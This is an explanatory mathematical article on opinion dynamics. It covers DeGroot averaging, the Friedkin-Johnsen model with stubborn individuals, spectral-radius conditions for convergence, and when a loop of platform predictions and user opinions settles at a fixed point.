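# Whether repeated algorithmic predictions settle people's opinions at a fixed point: stubborn individuals and spectral-radius conditions

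## Opinions as numbers, repeated averaging and what a fixed point is

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they hear the views of others. Social psychologists and statisticians built its classic models, which contained only people, between the 1950s and the 1990s. Today many people also take their views from feeds and recommendations, which software picks by predicting what each user thinks or will like. The prediction then helps cause the opinion. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts, and this influence can make the prediction more or less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares a video platform with a traffic service. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service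 that reports an empty road attracts drivers to it, and the road fills.

*Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) uses opinions about a proposed law as one of the cases that motivate its model. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 (wholly against) and 1 (wholly in favour). Every day a platform predicts that number for each user and recommends articles, videos and podcasts based on the prediction. The users read, watch, change their minds a little and argue with their friends. The platform observes the opinions they now express, retrains its model and predicts again the next day.

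Do opinions and predictions ever settle, so that tomorrow's are the same as today's? If they do, the values they settle at may or may not depend on people's innate opinions, the ones they held before friends or the platform influenced them. The outcome might also depend on the people who never change their opinions for their friends and those who ignore the platform. The mathematics for all of this already appears in the simplest case, which has friends but no platform.

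### People who average one another

In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they listen to. This is written x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) lists everyone's opinions in round t and W, the influence matrix, lists the weight each person gives to each opinion. W is *row-stochastic*, meaning that no weight is negative and every row sums to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 had each person give equal weight to everyone they listened to, themselves included. French wanted to measure social power, the share that one member's starting view has in the group's final view. Frank Harary later corrected and proved French's conditions for agreement. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed arbitrary weights. He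 had in mind a panel of experts who each hold a different probability distribution and need a common one.

An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If every opinion today is between 0.2 and 0.9, every opinion tomorrow will be too, because it is an average of today's. The lowest opinion in the group therefore never falls, and the highest never rises. Bullo (2022) sets the proof as a first exercise in *Lectures on Network Systems*. Plain averaging cannot produce polarisation, in the sense of opinions that end further apart than they began, so a model in which people drift to extremes must contain something besides averaging.

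Opinions can stay in range without settling, as an example with three people shows. A and C listen only to B, and B listens equally to A and C.

| Person | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Innate opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, A and C both adopt B's 0.8, while B moves to 0.5, the midpoint of 0 and 1. The opinions are now (0.8, 0.5, 0.8). In the next round, A and C adopt B's 0.5 and B adopts their 0.8, which gives (0.5, 0.8, 0.5). The opinions then alternate between these two states forever.

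A *fixed point* is a set of opinions that the update rule leaves unchanged. This chain has infinitely many, since any consensus is one. If all three people hold 0.65, for example, each person's new average is also 0.65. From the innate opinions above, the chain reaches none of them. The natural candidate is a consensus at 0.65, because the weighted average of the opinions, with a quarter of the weight on A, half on B and a quarter on C, is 0.65 at the start and in every round after it. But the opinions stay 0.15 above or below that value and keep swapping sides.

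Wu and colleagues build their influence matrix with equal weight on each neighbour and none on oneself, which gives exactly this table for three people in a line. French's rule also includes oneself, and the opinions then behave differently. A and C now give half their weight to themselves and half to B, and B gives a third to each of the three. From the same start, the opinions go to (0.4, 0.6, 0.9), then (0.5, 0.63, 0.75), then (0.57, 0.63, 0.69), and they approach a consensus at 0.629. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the final weights for this matrix as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so B, in the middle, has the most social power.

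### Eigenvalues, and why one chain settles and the other does not

An *eigenvalue* of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero list v satisfies M v = λ v, so multiplying v by M only stretches, shrinks or flips it. The *spectral radius* ρ(M) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues.

For the swapping chain the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and −1. The innate opinions (0, 0.8, 1) are a sum of three pieces, one for each eigenvalue:

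0.65 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.15 × (1, −1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, −1)

A round of averaging leaves the (1, 1, 1) piece unchanged because its eigenvalue is 1. It removes the (1, 0, −1) piece, the difference between A and C, because its eigenvalue is 0. The (1, −1, 1) piece has eigenvalue −1, so each round flips its sign without shrinking it, which produces the swapping. French's version of the chain has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so everything except the consensus piece shrinks toward zero. The eigenvalue 1/2 halves the gap between A and C each round, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

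Computing eigenvalues for a network of a million users is laborious, so it helps to have conditions on who listens to whom. The entry of Wᵐ in row i and column j is the weight that j's opinion today has in i's opinion m rounds later. W is *irreducible* if, for every pair of people, that entry is positive for some m, meaning that anyone can influence anyone else, perhaps through others. W is *primitive* if the same m works for every pair, so that after m rounds everyone's opinion includes a share of everyone's original opinion. The swapping chain is irreducible but not primitive, because A's opinion contains only B's original opinion after an odd number of rounds and only A's and C's after an even number.

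The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a classical result on matrices without negative entries, connects these properties to the eigenvalues. Three of its consequences matter here.

- A row-stochastic matrix has spectral radius exactly 1. The number 1 is an eigenvalue because averaging leaves a consensus unchanged, and no eigenvalue can be larger because averaging never widens the range.
- If the matrix is also irreducible, there is exactly one set of weights p, all positive and summing to 1, for which the weighted average p·x stays constant from round to round. For the swapping chain it is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).
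- If the matrix is primitive, every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and the powers Wᵗ approach a matrix in which every row is p. Everyone ends at the same weighted average, p·x(0), of the opinions they started with.

Proskurnikov and Tempo show that, for an irreducible W, the DeGroot model settles from every start if and only if W is primitive; otherwise it oscillates from almost every start. In an irreducible network, one person who gives some weight to their own last opinion is enough to make W primitive. If B keeps a weight of 0.1 on itself and splits the rest, the eigenvalue −1 becomes −0.9, and the swing shrinks by a tenth each round. Perpetual swapping is therefore not much of a worry in real groups. It matters more for proofs, because a model can have a fixed point that its own dynamics never reach.

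### Averaging with a constant term

Models with stubborn people or a platform usually take a slightly more general form, x(t+1) = M x(t) + b, where M is a square matrix, often a scaled-down W, and b is a constant list of numbers added in every round. Two examples are the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people hold on to part of their innate opinion, and the loop in which a platform predicts for each person exactly what that person last expressed.

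Suppose x̂ is a fixed point, so that x̂ = M x̂ + b. Subtracting this from the rule removes the constant:

x(t+1) − x̂ = M (x(t) − x̂)

After t rounds the gap to the fixed point is Mᵗ times the gap at the start. Bullo proves that the powers of M shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius ρ(M) is below 1. In that case 1 is not an eigenvalue of M, so the matrix I − M has an inverse (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged), and the rule converges from every start to the only fixed point, x̂ = (I − M)⁻¹ b. Conversely, if every start leads to the same limit, the difference between any two starts must vanish under repeated multiplication by M, which forces ρ(M) < 1.

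The spectral radius also determines how fast opinions converge, since in the long run each round multiplies the gap to the fixed point by roughly ρ(M). Cutting the gap by at least a factor of ten takes four rounds when ρ(M) is 0.5, 22 when it is 0.9, and 230 when it is 0.99. A loop that is certain to converge can therefore still be far from its limit after any period of practical interest.

When ρ(M) = 1 the argument breaks down, and even a single opinion can behave in several ways. With M = 1 and b = 0, every value is a fixed point and the opinion stays where it started. With M = −1 and b = 1, the only fixed point is 0.5, but an opinion that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. With M = 1 and b = 0.1, there is no fixed point, and the opinion rises by 0.1 at each step until it leaves the scale. Bullo's theorem covers the case b = 0. The powers of M still approach a limit, which is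 non-zero, if 1 is the only eigenvalue of absolute value 1 and has as many independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity. The limit of the opinions then depends on where they began. The spectral radius of a DeGroot model is always 1, which is why its consensus is an average of the starting opinions.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

The difference between having a fixed point and reaching it caused confusion in an older debate about forecasting. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome. If the forecaster publishes a figure corrected for this reaction, people react to that one too, and the corrections never end.

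In 1954, two papers examined whether a published forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) dealt with market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause no jumps in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's argument by drawing R in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must meet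 the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

This argument does not require a forecaster to find the correct forecast by trial and error. Suppose voters favour the underdog so strongly that R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 50 per cent comes true, but a pollster who starts at 70 and keeps correcting publishes 70, 30, 70, 30 without end, like B in the chain. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem required such corrections to converge, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, and it holds even if the corrections never converge.

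Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't ensure that a forecaster can find the correct figure. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster needs to know R to compute it, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never find out. A correct figure may also not exist if R jumps. For example, if voters turn out for the law only when the poll puts it below 50 per cent, no single published number comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dealt with the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. His efficient method uses only observed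 reactions and doesn't assume continuity. It finds forecasts that match outcomes on average, including within chosen groups of people, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow.

### Performative stability

A platform usually retrains its model rather than solving for a fixed point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model *performatively stable* if it has the smallest average error of all available models on the data that result from its own use. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. Wu and colleagues apply this definition to opinions. They call predictions f performatively stable if the platform would learn f again after showing content based on f and observing the resulting opinions.

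Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that carries a mark, +1 or −1. A model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θ × mark, and the real chance is 1/2 + (μ + εθ) × mark, where ε measures how strongly the prediction tilts the coin. Retraining replaces θ by μ + εθ. This is the earlier rule with a constant term, with ε in place of M, and it converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, then θ starts at 0, goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and approaches 0.267. At that point the model predicts a 77 per cent chance of heads for a coin marked +1, which matches the real chance.

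The stable model is accurate, but the model with the smallest average squared error is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. It predicts 90 per cent, the real chance rises to 80, and the error is 0.170 instead of 0.179, because an outcome is easier to predict when its chance is further from even. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the error *steering*, as opposed to learning. A platform that used it would gain by pushing people rather than by understanding them. At a stable point, nothing in the data shows that a better model exists, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which forecasts pass every test of agreement with the outcomes but explain none of the variation in them.

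As with the pollster, whether retraining reaches a stable point is a separate question. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is smooth and curved enough. The distance to the stable point then shrinks by a constant factor with each retraining. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. Their theory treats the population as a single distribution of data and does not model who listens to whom.

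## Stubborn people without an algorithm: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

When the DeGroot rule settles in an irreducible network, it ends in consensus. Real groups rarely reach one. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen accounted for this by letting people hold on to part of their innate opinion. In their model, each person mixes that opinion back into the average in every round:

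x(t+1) = (I − Λα) x* + Λα W x(t)

As before, x* lists the innate opinions and W is the influence matrix. Λα is a matrix with each person's peer susceptibility α on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a list by it scales each person's entry by their α. A person with α = 0.7 forms 70 per cent of each new opinion from the people they listen to and 30 per cent from their innate opinion. Someone with α = 1 only averages, as in the DeGroot model, while someone with α = 0 is fully stubborn and repeats the same opinion in every round. The discussion normally starts from the innate opinions, so x(0) = x*.

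The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also follows from a simple account of what people want. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, suppose that each person tries to minimise a total penalty. Disagreeing with a friend adds half the squared distance between the two opinions, and moving away from one's own innate opinion adds K times as much for the same distance. Taking their friends' current opinions as given, a person with d friends minimises the total by adopting the average of the d friends' opinions and K copies of their own innate opinion. This gives α = d/(d + K). If someone has two friends and counts their innate opinion as heavily as both friends' opinions together, K is 2 and α is 0.5.

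### The condition for settling

The rule has the form x(t+1) = M x(t) + b, with M = Λα W and b = (I − Λα) x*, so it converges from every start to a single fixed point exactly when the spectral radius ρ(Λα W) is below 1. In *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) show that this holds if and only if every person either has a peer susceptibility α below 1 or listens, directly or through others, to someone who does. They call a person who fails this condition *oblivious*. In an irreducible network, one person with α slightly below 1 is enough, because everyone listens to that person at least indirectly.

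*Ergodic Randomized Algorithms and Dynamics over Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and colleagues, 2013) gives the proof in a few lines, using the row sums of M. After t rounds, row i of Mᵗ sums to the share of i's opinion that still comes from the starting opinions. The rest comes from the innate opinions that people have added since. This share never grows. If someone with α below 1 is m steps away from i, that person's innate opinion reaches i within m + 1 rounds and i's share falls below 1. When this holds for everyone, after some number of rounds every share is at most some r below 1. After as many rounds again every share is at most r², then r³, so the powers of M shrink to zero. Conversely, oblivious people have α = 1 and listen only to one another, so they form a DeGroot model of their own, with spectral radius 1, whatever the others do.

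The condition is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't ensure quick convergence. In the chain from the previous section, A and C listen only to B, B listens equally to both, and the innate opinions are 0, 0.8 and 1. Suppose A has α = 0.9 and the other two have α = 1. The spectral radius is then 0.975, and all three opinions converge to A's innate opinion of 0, even though A gives B's opinion 90 per cent of the weight in each round. Reducing the distance to that limit by a factor of ten takes 90 rounds. If A is fully stubborn, the limit doesn't change, but the same reduction takes only seven rounds.

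Parsegov and colleagues prove that opinions also settle when some people are oblivious, as long as the oblivious people's own averaging settles. The limit then depends in part on the oblivious people's initial opinions. But if two oblivious people listen only to each other, they swap opinions forever, and the opinions of anyone who gives them weight keep oscillating too.

### The limit as a weighted average

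Putting the model's M and b into the general formula for the fixed point, x̂ = (I − M)⁻¹ b, gives

x̂ = (I − Λα W)⁻¹ (I − Λα) x*

The matrix in front of x* has no negative entries, and each of its rows sums to 1, since people who all shared one innate opinion would never move. Every final opinion is therefore a weighted average of innate opinions. The innate opinions of people with α = 1 get no weight, because those people's entries in I − Λα are zero. The opinions at the start of the discussion affect the final ones only if they are also the innate opinions, as they usually are, whereas in the DeGroot model the starting opinions always determine the final ones.

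For the chain, the limit depends on the susceptibilities as follows.

| α of A | α of B | α of C | Final opinions of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0.65, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35, 0.7, 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none: A and C keep swapping with B |

When A and C are fully stubborn, B hears an average of 0.5 in every round. With α = 0.5, B ends at 0.65, halfway between that average and the innate 0.8. With α = 1, B ends at 0.5, regardless of the innate opinion. When all three have α = 0.5, A ends at half of B's final opinion and C ends at half of it plus 0.5. B's final opinion b then satisfies b = 0.525 + 0.25b, so b = 0.7. The opinions approach this limit through (0.4, 0.65, 0.9), (0.325, 0.725, 0.825) and (0.363, 0.688, 0.863). They still overshoot, but each swing is half the size of the one before, because multiplying W by α = 0.5 changes its eigenvalue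 −1 to −0.5.

Stubbornness thus produces lasting disagreement without polarisation. With all three at α = 0.5, A and C end 0.5 apart after starting 1 apart.

### Reading the weights as a random walk

The effect of stubborn people is easiest to see if one lists the fully stubborn people, S, separately from the others, O. Suppose everyone in O has α = 1 and can reach someone in S. Write W_OO for the weights that people in O give one another and W_OS for those they give to the stubborn. The final opinions of the others then satisfy x̂_O = W_OO x̂_O + W_OS x*_S, so

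x̂_O = (I − W_OO)⁻¹ W_OS x*_S

Everyone who isn't stubborn ends at a weighted average of the stubborn people's opinions. The weight of a stubborn person in someone's final opinion is the probability that a random walk starting at that someone ends at the stubborn person. At each step, the walk moves to someone the current person listens to, with probability equal to the weight the current person gives them, and it stops at the first fully stubborn person. F is the matrix of probabilities that a walk from each person in O stops at each person in S. A walk either stops after one step or continues from someone in O, so F = W_OS + W_OO F. The solution is F = (I − W_OO)⁻¹ W_OS, which matches the formula for opinions.

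In the chain, a walk from B stops at A or C with equal probability, so B's final opinion is 0.5. A longer example has five people in a line, with fully stubborn people at the two ends holding 0 and 1. The three between them give equal weight to their two neighbours. A walk from the person next to the 0 end reaches the 1 end first with probability 1/4, so that person's final opinion is 1/4. The other two settle at 1/2 and 3/4. These three people are completely open, yet they disagree permanently because the two ends influence each of them to different degrees.

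The random walk also covers partly open people. Ghaderi and Srikant give each of them an extra stopping point that holds their innate opinion. Each time the walk visits a person, it ends at that person's stopping point with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves on. When all three people in the chain have α = 0.5, a walk from B ends at B's own stopping point with probability 2/3 and at A's or C's with probability 1/6 each. This gives 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.7, as in the table.

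If friends give each other's opinions equal weight, people's final opinions also match the voltages in an electrical circuit. Each friendship is an identical wire, and each stubborn person is a battery whose voltage is that person's opinion. Everyone else's final opinion is the voltage at their point in the circuit.

### How long it takes

Ghaderi and Srikant measure convergence time as T = 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the spectral radius of Λα W. They study how T grows with the number of people, n, when the number of stubborn people stays fixed. Without stubborn people, a group in which everyone listens to everyone agrees after about one round, whatever its size. On a ring, where each person has two neighbours, the time grows as n². With a stubborn person, the fully connected group can take longer than the ring. The table shows roughly how many rounds eleven people, one of them stubborn, need to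 cut the gap to the fixed point by a factor of ten.

| The stubborn person | Everyone listens to everyone | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| counts the innate opinion as one more friend (K = 1) | 275 | 102 |
| is fully stubborn | 22 | 56 |

In the fully connected group with K = 1, the stubborn person has ten friends, so their innate opinion makes up only 1/11 of each new opinion they form. Each of the others gives the stubborn person a weight of 1/10. Both fractions shrink as the group grows, so the time to settle grows as n². The other members agree with one another almost at once, then move together slowly toward the stubborn person's innate opinion. If the stubborn person never moves, only the 1/10 weight slows the group down, and the time grows as n. On the ring, the stubborn person's neighbours give that person much more weight, but the influence has to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

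Ghaderi and Srikant point out that adding fully stubborn people, or making existing stubborn people more stubborn, generally speeds convergence, even if they disagree with one another. They also suggest, as a heuristic they have not proved, that an advertiser who can convince only a few people choose those with the most connections.

These long times occur only when a large network has few stubborn people. No eigenvalue of Λα W can exceed the largest peer susceptibility, since that is the matrix's largest row sum. If nobody has an α above 0.9, 22 rounds cut the gap by a factor of ten, whether the group has ten people or ten million. Ravazzi and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most people in a social network are at least somewhat stubborn. If they are right, the slow cases are a minor concern for the model without a platform.

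### Random meetings and opinions that never settle

So far everyone has updated at the same moment, after hearing everyone they listen to, but people mostly talk to one person at a time. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models such conversations as random meetings. At each meeting, a regular person moves a fraction θ of the way toward the other person's opinion. Stubborn people, who might be party leaders or media outlets, never move.

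In their simplest case, one regular person meets two stubborn people, with opinions fixed at 0 and 1, equally often and moves halfway toward the opinion of whichever one they meet. This corresponds to B between a fully stubborn A and C, with α = 1. Under simultaneous updating, B settles at 0.5. With random meetings, B moves from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 and never settles.

Binary notation shows how B's opinion is distributed over time. Halving a number between 0 and 1 shifts its binary digits one place to the right. Meeting A then puts a 0 in the first place, and meeting C puts a 1 there. After many meetings, the digits of B's opinion are a string of coin flips, with the latest first, so the opinion is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Eventually, a long run of meetings with C brings B's opinion as close to 1 as one likes, and a long run with A brings it as close to 0. The probability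 distribution of B's opinion settles, although the opinion on any particular day remains unpredictable.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove this in general. If every regular person listens, directly or through others, to some stubborn person, the joint distribution of opinions converges to one that doesn't depend on the regular people's initial opinions. If someone hears from stubborn people with different opinions, their own opinion fluctuates forever and never reaches lasting agreement with anyone else's. If all the stubborn people who reach someone hold the same opinion, that person converges to it.

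The proof applies the same random meetings in reverse order. In the binary example, this means adding each new digit at the end of the string. Later digits then matter less and less, so the number converges. At any moment, the reversed process has the same distribution as the original process, so the original process also converges in distribution, even though the opinion keeps jumping.

Smaller steps make the fluctuations smaller. For B the variance is θ/(4(2 − θ)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.29 when θ is 0.5 and 0.11 when θ is 0.1. B's long-run average opinion is 0.5 in both cases. In general, a person's long-run average is the random walk's weighted average of stubborn opinions, with the weights set by how often people meet and how far their opinions move. In very large networks where stubborn people have few links and opinions mix quickly, most regular people have nearly the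 same average and variance. They may still disagree at any given moment, because their fluctuations need not coincide.

Ravazzi and colleagues constructed a random-meeting version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. At each meeting, a person moves slightly back toward their innate opinion, by an amount chosen so that the expected change matches the original rule. Opinions never stop oscillating, but their averages over time converge to x̂, the fixed point of the simultaneous model. Convergence is slower because the error no longer shrinks by a constant factor per round. Anyone looking for x̂ in data on real conversations should therefore average over a long period, since opinions on any one day may be far from it.

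### The model and real discussion groups

Friedkin and Johnsen acknowledged that influence doesn't really happen in simultaneous rounds, and the participants in their original experiments talked in pairs and at different times. The result on time averages gives some justification for using the simpler model with simultaneous rounds anyway.

Parsegov and colleagues reproduce the influence matrix of one four-person group, reconstructed from experimental data. One member gives all weight to their own opinion and is fully stubborn. The other three give themselves weights of 0.21 to 0.29, and their susceptibility to peers is 1 minus that weight, or 0.71 to 0.79. If the stubborn member starts at 0.75 and the others at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.85, the model splits the group into two pairs. The two who started at 0.25 end at 0.60, and the one who started at 0.85 ends at 0.75 with the stubborn member. The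 stubborn member's opinion makes up 53 to 55 per cent of each of the others' final opinions, although none of them gives that member a direct weight above 0.45. The rest of this influence comes through the other two. The spectral radius is about 0.45, so three rounds cut the gap to the final opinions by a factor of about ten.

The weights come from the group's own data, so this example shows that the model can describe a real group. Predicting a new group's final opinions is harder, because it requires knowing the group's weights and susceptibilities in advance.

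The influence matrix has no negative weights, so nobody in the model moves away from an opinion because of who holds it. Parsegov and colleagues found no experimental evidence that such repulsion is common in groups. Researchers had sometimes observed it between two people, under special conditions.

Groups also usually discuss several topics, and opinions on one can constrain opinions on another. Parsegov and colleagues give the example of attitudes to fish and to salmon. They add a matrix C that mixes each person's opinions across topics after the averaging step, and show that the system converges from every starting point if and only if ρ(Λα W) × ρ(C) is below 1. Their example uses the same four-person network, with positive numbers for liking and a stubborn member who likes fish but dislikes salmon. If the topics are independent, another member who starts at 25 on both ends at 60 for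 fish and −19 for salmon. When C links the two attitudes, that member ends at 39 and 12. Because the final opinion of salmon changes sign, knowing who listens to whom isn't enough to predict even whether someone ends up for or against.

Susceptibility may change from one discussion to the next. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, had 30 small groups discuss 15 problems in sequence, each a choice between a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a low payoff. A participant's opinion was the lowest level of confidence, from 0 to 1, at which they would take the risk. The experiment tested whether people who influence the outcome of one discussion give more weight to themselves in the next, while those who fail to influence it become more open. The results supported this theory. A member's accumulated influence on earlier problems affected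 their behaviour on the next one, and the effect grew along the sequence.

They measure a member's influence by the average weight of that member's initial opinion in everyone's final opinion. When all three people in the chain have α = 0.5, this is 4/9 for B and 5/18 each for A and C. In their simulations, the feedback from influence to self-weight usually moves one member toward complete stubbornness and all the others toward complete openness. By the limit formula, such a group ends close to that member's innate opinion on every issue. A group whose members all have equal influence stays equal. The experiment tests how the weights evolve more than it tests the averaging rule. It suggests that treating Λα and W as constants is reasonable for one discussion but not for a year of discussions.

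Questions with a correct answer are a harder case, because people might recognise the truth when they hear it. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on when groups agree on the truth and when they abandon it. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) concludes that the model substantially clarifies how truth wins in groups. *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017), a university news release on the work, describes groups that settle on true or false positions depending on their system of influence. The update rule does not take into account whether an opinion is correct, so a group can reach the truth only if its weights favour the members who already hold it. A stubborn member who is wrong pulls the others as strongly as one who is right.

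## When a loop of perfect predictions converges

Wu and colleagues add a platform to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People still argue with their friends and keep part of their initial opinion, but the platform now influences that initial opinion. Each day has three steps.

1. The platform shows everyone content based on its predictions f(t), one number per person. This moves people's starting opinions for the day to x_init(t) = (I − Λβ) x* + Λβ f(t), where Λβ is the matrix with each person's platform susceptibility β on the diagonal.
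2. People discuss for K rounds by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, holding on to the day's starting opinions instead of their innate ones: x(k+1) = (I − Λα) x_init(t) + Λα W x(k).
3. The platform observes the opinions people express at the end of the discussion, retrains, and issues f(t+1).

Someone with an innate opinion of 0.2 and β = 0.5, for whom the platform predicts 0.6, starts the day at 0.4. If that person is stubborn toward friends, they hold to this shifted opinion rather than to their innate 0.2. Each morning, people's opinions reset to a mix of their innate opinion and the new prediction, so yesterday's arguments affect today's opinions only because the platform recorded the result.

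Wu and colleagues first study perfect prediction, where f(t+1) is exactly the opinion each person last expressed. The first prediction, f(1), is the innate opinion, so the first day is an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen discussion. The table follows the chain of A, B and C from the earlier sections, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 for everyone and discussions that last until opinions settle (K infinite).

| Day | Predictions for A, B and C | Opinions expressed that evening |
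|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.350, 0.700, 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.350, 0.700, 0.850 | 0.429, 0.683, 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.429, 0.683, 0.804 | 0.448, 0.681, 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.448, 0.681, 0.791 | 0.452, 0.680, 0.788 |
| Limit | 0.453, 0.680, 0.787 | 0.453, 0.680, 0.787 |

On day 2, A starts at 0.175, halfway between the innate 0 and the predicted 0.35, and ends the day at 0.429, so the prediction was 0.08 too low. A perfect prediction matches yesterday's opinions exactly, but it differs from today's until the loop has settled. By day 4 the error for A is 0.004.

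### One day as a single matrix

Write s for the day's starting opinions. Applying the discussion rule twice gives

x(1) = (I − Λα) s + Λα W s

x(2) = (I − Λα) s + Λα W (I − Λα) s + (Λα W)² s

Every further round adds a term of the same kind. After K rounds the expressed opinions are Ψ s, with

Ψ = (I − Λα) + Λα W (I − Λα) + … + (Λα W)ᴷ⁻¹ (I − Λα) + (Λα W)ᴷ

The entry of Ψ in row i and column j is the weight of j's starting opinion in the opinion i expresses that evening. It is also the probability that the random walk described earlier, starting at i and taking at most K steps, ends at j. When K is infinite, the last term vanishes and Ψ becomes (I − Λα W)⁻¹ (I − Λα), the matrix that gives the Friedkin-Johnsen limit.

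For the chain with every α at 0.5 and K infinite, Ψ is

| | A's start | B's start | C's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A expresses | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 |
| B expresses | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 |
| C expresses | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 |

Putting the three steps of the day together gives the rule for the whole loop:

f(t+1) = Ψ [(I − Λβ) x* + Λβ f(t)]

This again has the form x(t+1) = M x(t) + b, with M = Ψ Λβ and b = Ψ (I − Λβ) x*. Each time step is now a day of the loop instead of a round of discussion.

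### Why the predictions settle

Wu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the loop settles under perfect prediction, whatever the platform susceptibilities are, if the network is connected, friendship is mutual, each person weights their friends equally, and at least one person has α below 1. The proof depends on how large ρ(ΨΛβ) can be.

The spectral radius of ΨΛβ can't exceed 1. The entries of Ψ are probabilities, and each row sums to 1 because the walk always stops somewhere. Row i of ΨΛβ therefore sums to a weighted average of people's β, which is at most 1, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest row sum in absolute value.

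If ρ(ΨΛβ) is below 1, the theorem on averaging with a constant term applies directly. The loop converges from any first predictions to

x̂ = (I − ΨΛβ)⁻¹ Ψ (I − Λβ) x*

This happens whenever every β is below 1. By the same reasoning as for the Friedkin-Johnsen condition, it also happens when some β equal 1 if everyone's expressed opinion draws, directly or through earlier days' predictions, on the starting opinion of someone with β below 1. That is enough because such a person brings in some of their innate opinion every morning.

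Otherwise ρ(ΨΛβ) is exactly 1, and some people never draw on anyone with β below 1. Call them the closed group. Its members give weight only to one another, since anyone who gave weight to an outsider would draw on whatever the outsider draws on. They also give weight only to members with β = 1, whose starting opinions are simply the platform's predictions. Ordering people so that the closed group comes last splits the rule in two:

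outsiders: f_out(t+1) = P f_out(t) + Q f_in(t) + b_out

closed group: f_in(t+1) = G f_in(t)

P, Q and G are the corresponding blocks of ΨΛβ. The closed group has no constant term, because the innate opinions that enter each morning never reach it. This rules out the steady drift that a constant term can cause when the spectral radius is 1. For the outsiders, ρ(P) is below 1, since each of them eventually draws on someone with β below 1. If the closed group settles, the outsiders settle too, because the input they receive settles.

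The closed group could still swap opinions forever, as the plain DeGroot chain does. A person who keeps some weight on their own opinion prevents this, and everyone with α below 1 keeps a weight of at least 1 − α on their own starting opinion. No part of the group can consist only of people with α = 1 who listen only to one another. To see why, take someone with α = 1 whose nearest person with α below 1 is d friendships away. If d is at most K, the starting opinion of the person with α below 1 gets some weight the same evening. If d is larger, some weight goes to someone K friendships closer, and the influence covers up to K more friendships each day until it reaches such a person. Each subgroup whose members all influence one another and are influenced by nobody else therefore contains someone with a positive self-weight. That makes its part of G primitive, so its powers converge by the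 Perron-Frobenius theorem. The opinions of members outside these subgroups end up as weighted averages of the opinions inside them, just as opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model end up as averages of those of the fully stubborn.

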